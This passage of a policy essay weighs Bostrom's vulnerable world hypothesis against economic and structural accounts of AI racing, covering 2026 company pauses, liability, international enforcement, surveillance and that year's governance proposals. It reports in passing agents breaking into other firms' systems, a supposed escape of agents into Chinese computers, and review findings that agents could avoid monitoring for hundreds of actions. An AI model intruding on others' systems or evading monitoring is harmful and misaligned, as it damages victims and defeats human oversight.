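| Collective action, as a coordination game | A company slows down if it expects its rivals to do the same | Anthropic's delay, if it expected Google to continue |

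The economic accounts make the most specific predictions. A company whose agents have broken into other firms may lose customers and face lawsuits, so a pause can be in its own interest even in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's change of policy in February also fits these accounts, because a company with a lead can wait without falling behind. The leaders' joint calls for a slower pace fit a coordination game better, since a company that wanted to pull ahead would gain little from a limit that also applied to itself. But these calls are weak evidence, because a company might endorse a limit that it expected governments never to impose.

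The November delay would be the best evidence of costly restraint, if it was costly. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's blog post on Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. In October, Anthropic's share-sale prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

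A six-week delay is also small compared with how much the work has sped up. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before. Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work, so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

### Why short pauses settle little

The claim that catastrophe is the default outcome concerns a level of capability that AI may not have reached. Companies might pause easily while the potential gains are modest but rush once they are close to superintelligence, or they might become more careful as the danger grows. Their conduct in 2026 fits both possibilities, and nobody knows how fast they would have developed AI if they had coordinated.

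Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the default claim is true of AI. She judges that short pauses after incidents were 60 per cent likely if the claim is true and 70 per cent likely if it is false. After seeing such pauses, she should lower her estimate only to about 27 per cent. A few more pauses of the same kind might be better evidence of how companies respond to bad publicity than of whether civilization will survive.

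The lack of a disaster after each pause is weak evidence too. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recounts how NASA came to treat each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. An AI company could make the same mistake if it resumed training after every incident and treated each month without another as evidence that its safeguards worked. But the paper selects organizations known to have failed, so it can't show how often this kind of reasoning ends in disaster.

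The checks on OpenAI's repairs were also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when The Straits Times reported it in October.

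Better evidence may come soon. According to CNA, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Meeting those dates would show that the companies can carry out a modest joint promise. It would be much more informative if a company about to overtake its rivals stopped, let outsiders confirm this, and stayed stopped while the others continued. If a company instead kept going after its own evaluators told it that a system was probably uncontrollable, that would be strong evidence for the third premise.

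## Whether the vulnerable world hypothesis changes policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether catastrophe is the default outcome. Bostrom thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis gives them a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 20 per cent chance should give that reason about a fifth of the weight it would have if the hypothesis were certain, which could still be enough to act on. But the hypothesis changes policy only if it supports measures that structural-risk and collective-action accounts don't already support.

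### What each account recommends

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing the world far more effectively. He rejects the first as a general remedy because almost all invention everywhere would have to stop, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Better motives would usually help too little.

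Bostrom favours slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it helps to develop defences before the weapons they protect against. In AI, this would favour safety research over research that only makes models more capable.

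Some dangers may have no adequate defence, so Bostrom turns to policing and global governance. He takes global governance to include the ability to "regulate development races".

For an AI race, global governance matters much more than policing. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic policing could even worsen a Type-2a vulnerability, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. Policing also matters less for Type-2b vulnerabilities in which the harm builds slowly and states can punish people afterwards. Delegation to AI may fit this description if inspectors can read firms' records, but less so if the inspectors have come to depend on the same AI systems.

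Zwetsloot and Dafoe want more social scientists and historians to work on AI policy, because these scholars study how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone wanting them. The two also recommend working on shared norms and institutions. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve the pressure to take risks by regulating all competitors at once and deciding who pays for harm. Their main obstacle is usually regulators' lack of resources and expertise. Between countries, no overarching authority can do the same. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

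An economist would start with the harm an action does to people other than the person who takes it. A tax or legal liability makes that person pay for the harm, and a side payment rewards restraint. A verified agreement lets each side hold back without fearing that the other will cheat. Nielsen suggests a tax on AI danger, similar to a carbon tax, but he expects it to be complicated. Officials would have to put a price on future harms as well as present ones, and some models also bring large benefits to people who never pay for them. Anonymous volunteers who release a model for free would be hard to tax.

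### An agreement to slow frontier development

All three accounts would support a verified agreement among the leading developers. Economic models are most useful for deciding how strict it should be. In Gan's main case, the common rule that best serves the three racing labs extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Governments might find that delay unacceptable, but a rule that added no more than 12 months would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. This is about two fifths of the reduction from the full rule, with less than a quarter of the delay.

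The timing of the agreement also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI systems that are already ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause. If safety research needs two years to catch up with the leading system, even a complete halt leaves some risk for those two years. Developers can avoid that period of risk if they agree to pace themselves before their systems get so far ahead.

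Gan points out that an agreement everyone keeps leaves each lab's position in the race unchanged, so a lab that secretly sped up would still gain. Inspectors would therefore need to see companies' unreleased work. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The US Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

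The vulnerable world hypothesis adds little to the design of such an agreement, though it gives reason to doubt that one agreement would be enough. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, but warns that these measures protect against only some dangers and perhaps only for a while.

### Liability for delegated decisions

Liability instead leaves each firm to decide how much to delegate and charges it for any harm that results, which can make delegation safer without stopping it. Suppose a firm saves £50,000 a year by letting an AI system approve its safety certificates, and this creates a 1 per cent chance each year of doing £10 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is £100,000 a year, so a firm that had to pay for it would not delegate in this way. But if the firm spent £20,000 a year on a human checker who reduced the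 risk by nine tenths, the expected harm would fall to £10,000, and the firm would still gain £20,000 a year by delegating.

This doesn't work if the firm cannot pay. A firm worth £2 million can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is £20,000 a year without the checker and £2,000 with one. The checker costs £20,000 and saves the firm £18,000, so the firm does without. Compulsory insurance or a law requiring the check would help.

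No firm could pay for the devastation of a civilization, and the courts that would order payment might not survive. If people slowly lost influence by delegating decisions to AI, a claimant would also struggle to show which of many millions of decisions had caused the harm. In either case, governments would need taxes or safety rules that applied before the harm occurred. The size of the loss changes the best policy here, but economists already recommend acting in advance when the person responsible could not pay afterwards.

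On the structural-risk account, delegation to AI might also weaken the courts themselves. A judge who relied on AI to understand an AI system's decision might be a poor check on that system. If so, liability would work best in the early years, when people could still judge the evidence independently.

### An international body with powers of enforcement

Opinions differ more on a standing international body that could enforce limits on AI. Bostrom thinks that effective global governance would make a Type-2a vulnerability "trivial" to solve, since it could prohibit the destructive act, but he acknowledges that creating such governance would be very difficult. In his nuclear example, a global authority could order every state to disarm and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or keep some weapons itself to deter cheating. A body for AI might license the largest training runs, inspect data centres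 and shut down those that broke the rules.

The body would have to reliably secure states' cooperation where they most wanted to refuse, though not on everything. The hypothesis does not require it to be fully legitimate. Bostrom notes that one superpower could in theory become dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. For AI this would be dangerous, because a country that sought such dominance would give its rivals a strong reason to race.

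Zwetsloot and Dafoe put more weight on consent than Bostrom does. They point out that even hostile countries have sometimes cooperated to contain a new technology because they shared the danger, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their approach would be easier to begin than his, but a country could leave such a treaty when its interests changed, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

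An economist would ask whether a measure short of a world authority would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan uses, independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government limits it. The forecasters judge that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. That estimate is a guess, and a government could apply the limit only to companies within its reach. But if the estimate is roughly right, the case for a world authority depends on how much of the remaining risk it could remove.

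### Building institutions before the danger is plain

Bostrom argues that governments may need to build institutions before they can see the danger clearly. Countries take time to understand why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up enforcement. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The deadline for action could come soon after a clear warning, or even before it if people can plausibly deny the danger or if explaining it in public would help someone cause it.

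Suppose a dangerous technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, with three years' warning, and a working treaty takes ten years to build. If governments wait for the warning, the treaty will be at least seven years late. If they start now, it will be ready in time in half the cases, and if they start in five years, it will be ready in time in only a quarter.

The Cold War is Bostrom's main evidence that a clear danger may not produce quick agreement. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start by accident, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and after decades of effort the superpowers had disarmed only partly. Bostrom grants that a greater danger might have made governments more willing to cooperate, but he calls that possibility "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

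The general advice to start early does not depend on the vulnerable world hypothesis. In the same year, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that work on institutions for AI should start while times were relatively calm, because governments might otherwise have to argue in the middle of a crisis about how to make decisions as well as what to decide. Ordinary economic reasoning also supports starting early on anything that takes longer to build than the likely warning time.

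Economists also see value in waiting, because governments may learn which institutions they need. This is a weak reason to put off training inspectors, since a government can give them other work if AI turns out to be safe. It is a much stronger reason to delay creating a world authority that nobody could later dismantle.

Bostrom's advice about what to build early is more distinctive. Because nobody knows which invention will be a black ball, he sees a reason to develop a general capacity for policing and governance, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's institutions would deal with AI. A destructive discovery might spread online within hours, so Bostrom suggests that a state could develop the means of intensive surveillance in advance but leave most of them unused.

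Governments already know that AI may be dangerous and roughly what they would have to inspect, so they can prepare to monitor data centres without preparing to monitor everyone. The argument for preparing to monitor everyone is stronger for inventions that nobody foresees, including those that advanced AI might discover.

### Whether one company should pause alone

Bostrom thinks one actor's decision to be more cautious "may not help much" with a Type-2a vulnerability and would achieve almost nothing with a Type-2b one. A company considering a pause might therefore want to know whether racing is a Type-2a or a Type-2b vulnerability.

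How much a lab achieves by slowing down alone depends on the number of competitors. In Gan's model, one lab out of three that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, a little less than its one-third share of the industry. One lab among a thousand equal competitors would presumably achieve very little.

A leading company controls a large share of the acts that make up a race, so its pause could matter even if each act is small. A company that applied the Type-2b label to racing, because a race consists of many small acts, might miss this and conclude that no company should bother to pause.

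A pause also affects what rivals do. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a slight slowdown depends on the size of the winner's prize relative to the stake each lab would have anyway. With three labs, the others also slow down if the prize is more than three times the stake, and speed up if it is less. In the main case the ratio is exactly three, so a slight slowdown doesn't change their speed, but a large one makes them slow down somewhat.

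Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about leading firms. In the pacing case of their model, a firm that gets far enough ahead of safety research stops until the research or its rival catches up. It can also rely somewhat on the rival's own wish to avoid disaster. Tan's model supports the opposite choice, because the rival in that model will deploy an equally dangerous system whatever the first firm does. A firm therefore needs to know whether its rivals can see it pause and still have time to respond.

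Even if rivals do not respond, a short delay can be worthwhile. Bostrom criticizes the excuse that "if I don't develop it, somebody else will". He argues that if a scientist's work had no effect on when a discovery was made, it would be a waste of time and the scientist should stop for that reason.

For example, a new capability might bring a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month until defences are ready two years from now. The total chance of disaster is 21.4 per cent if the capability arrives today and 20.6 per cent if it arrives a month later. For a disaster that would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold, a one-month delay would save more than nine million lives on average. A pause could therefore benefit the public greatly, even though the company that causes the delay might lose money.

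The same reasoning complicates the claim that caution achieves almost nothing in a Type-2b case. In the earlier example, four billion people each saved £300 by doing something that cost the world £500 trillion in total. If one person abstained, civilization would be in practically the same danger. But if the harms simply added up, that person would spare others £125,000 of damage, which gives an unselfish person a good reason to abstain. If the damage instead came all at once at a threshold that everyone else was certain to cross, abstaining would do no good.

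A supplier has much more influence over delegation than a user does. An office worker who stops using AI changes one person's work, while a company with hundreds of millions of users could have its systems ask for human approval before they signed a contract or dismissed an employee. Some customers would switch to a less cautious supplier, but others would accept the default, so the company could change many decisions without waiting for a treaty.

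### Surveillance and concentrated power

The most controversial part of Bostrom's paper is a thought experiment called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If a system detects suspicious behaviour, a "freedom officer" looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments might misuse such a system.

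He describes it mainly as protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a single person might destroy a city. An agreement to slow frontier AI would require much less intrusion into private life, because inspectors could focus on a few companies and their data centres. Limits on delegation to AI might require more intrusion. People use AI for private letters, medical questions and political arguments, so an authority that monitored how much everyone relied on it would learn a great deal about what they thought.

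Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority enforce its views. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might also become cautious and conventional. A world government could be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, no country would be free to show that a different way worked better. Its officials might also be remote from the people they governed and drift away from the public interest.

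AI could make such failures harder to reverse. In a note, Bostrom imagines rulers whose automated police and robot workers would let them kill much of their own population without causing a revolt or wrecking the economy. He adds that the same technology could weaken their motive to do so, because they could stay in power without killing people and would have enough wealth to support everyone. But people would then depend on their rulers' goodwill, which resembles the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that used AI to guard against one vulnerability could therefore create another.

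Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), criticize influential work on existential risk for recommending dangerous ways of reducing it. They worry that governments could misuse fear of extinction to justify exceptional measures, and they want policy recommendations to be more democratic. Such misuse is a serious problem for Bostrom's proposals, because the people who assess the danger might gain power by exaggerating it. Democratic control also has a practical advantage, since people who distrust an authority have more reason to evade its rules. But it may be slow, and voters in one country can still approve risks that fall on people in another.

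A remedy can be too dangerous to be worth adopting even if its benefit is large. Suppose a world authority would cost £1 trillion a year and cut the annual chance of a £500 trillion disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. It would prevent an expected £2 trillion of damage a year, which is more than it costs. But if it also had a 0.3 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny as bad as the disaster, the expected benefit would fall to £0.5 trillion, which is less than it costs. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but the result depends as much on the chance of tyranny as on the chance of disaster.

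Bostrom replies that he offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger governance, which other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether surveillance or world government would be desirable overall. This is a fair defence of the paper's logic, but it also means that nobody can settle that question by appealing to the hypothesis alone.

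Bostrom suggests ways to make surveillance less dangerous. A system could require several independent groups to consent before anyone used it, and could reveal only the information an official legitimately needed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one in a crisis. That is possible, but the project would also leave behind equipment that a later government could use without the safeguards.

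Nielsen doubts that the protection would be worth living under Big Brother surveillance, and suspects that there are other solutions. He also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting freedom and privacy at least as well as they are protected today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, since no mathematical proof could cover the behaviour of real institutions.

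Nielsen finds it encouraging that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. This is weak evidence about a world authority because Apple, unlike such an authority, has competitors and has to obey governments. A better reason for hope is that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so he expects some of their worst abuses would be fairly easy to prevent. He has not yet worked out a design.

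### Bostrom's later proposals for AI

Bostrom's more recent work on AI relies much less on stronger policing and world government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence within a framework set by government, while investors around the world buy shares in them. He argues that this would be more practical and inclusive than a secret national project or an international laboratory, especially if little time remains.

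The proposal makes sense without the vulnerable world hypothesis. Wide share ownership gives people part of the winner's profits even if their own country loses the race. This is close to Tan's remedy of sharing the prize, and it should weaken one reason to race. But shareholders could still profit from risks that fall on everyone else, so the scheme would depend on how good the government's safety framework was.

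In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs the danger of superintelligence against the deaths it might prevent among people alive today, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A rough calculation shows why delay can be harmful on this view. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worth it for people now alive only if it reduces the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's main case, a delay of at most 12 months still reduces the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, well above this threshold. A delay might fall below the threshold if the danger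 were small or if a badly run pause did little to reduce the danger.

This is less of a change of mind than it may seem. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom described a "bleeding world hypothesis", in which the world is already losing so much to ageing, disease and other causes that delay is a disaster. He accepted that someone who cared a great deal about those losses might worry more about them than about dangerous inventions. The later paper applies one version of that concern to AI, by considering how much safety each month of waiting would add. People who agree on whether the world is vulnerable can still disagree about that.

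### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals for restraining AI appeared in autumn 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord. The United States and China also agreed to talks on AI and a channel for incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

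| Proposal | What it involves | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | US support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI | Collective action |
| Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation | Collective action |
| White House Accord | Safety controls and audits at each company | Preventing accidents and misuse |
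| US–China dialogue | Talks between governments and a channel for AI incidents | Structural risk |

The letter and Amodei's steps both address the fear that a company which slows down will lose to its rivals. Evaluators inside a company could reveal its unannounced progress, which would give rivals time to respond. The letter also fits the advice to start early, because governments can develop ways to verify a slowdown before they agree to one. Neither proposal depends on the claim that devastation is the default outcome, so an economist who thought catastrophe was only moderately likely could support both.

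If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick explanation through a channel for reporting incidents could prevent a crisis, even if neither country slowed its AI development. Someone who asks, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, whether a technology leads to "greater uncertainty or misunderstanding" would look for this danger, but a payoff table whose only choices are racing and pausing could easily leave it out.

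The accord deals mainly with each company's own systems. According to Gan, it calls for internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies say they are "committed to doing this", but the text sets no penalties.

None of the four would create the general capacity Bostrom describes, though any of them could be a step towards it. A government that learned to verify a slowdown in AI would gain experience with one dangerous technology but would still be unprepared for an easily made virus.

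The accord acknowledges that governments may later turn its commitments into law. Gan points out that such laws would make the audits binding but still let each company choose its own pace. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings would be a natural place to discuss a slower pace, but the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even meetings about standards may raise antitrust concerns.
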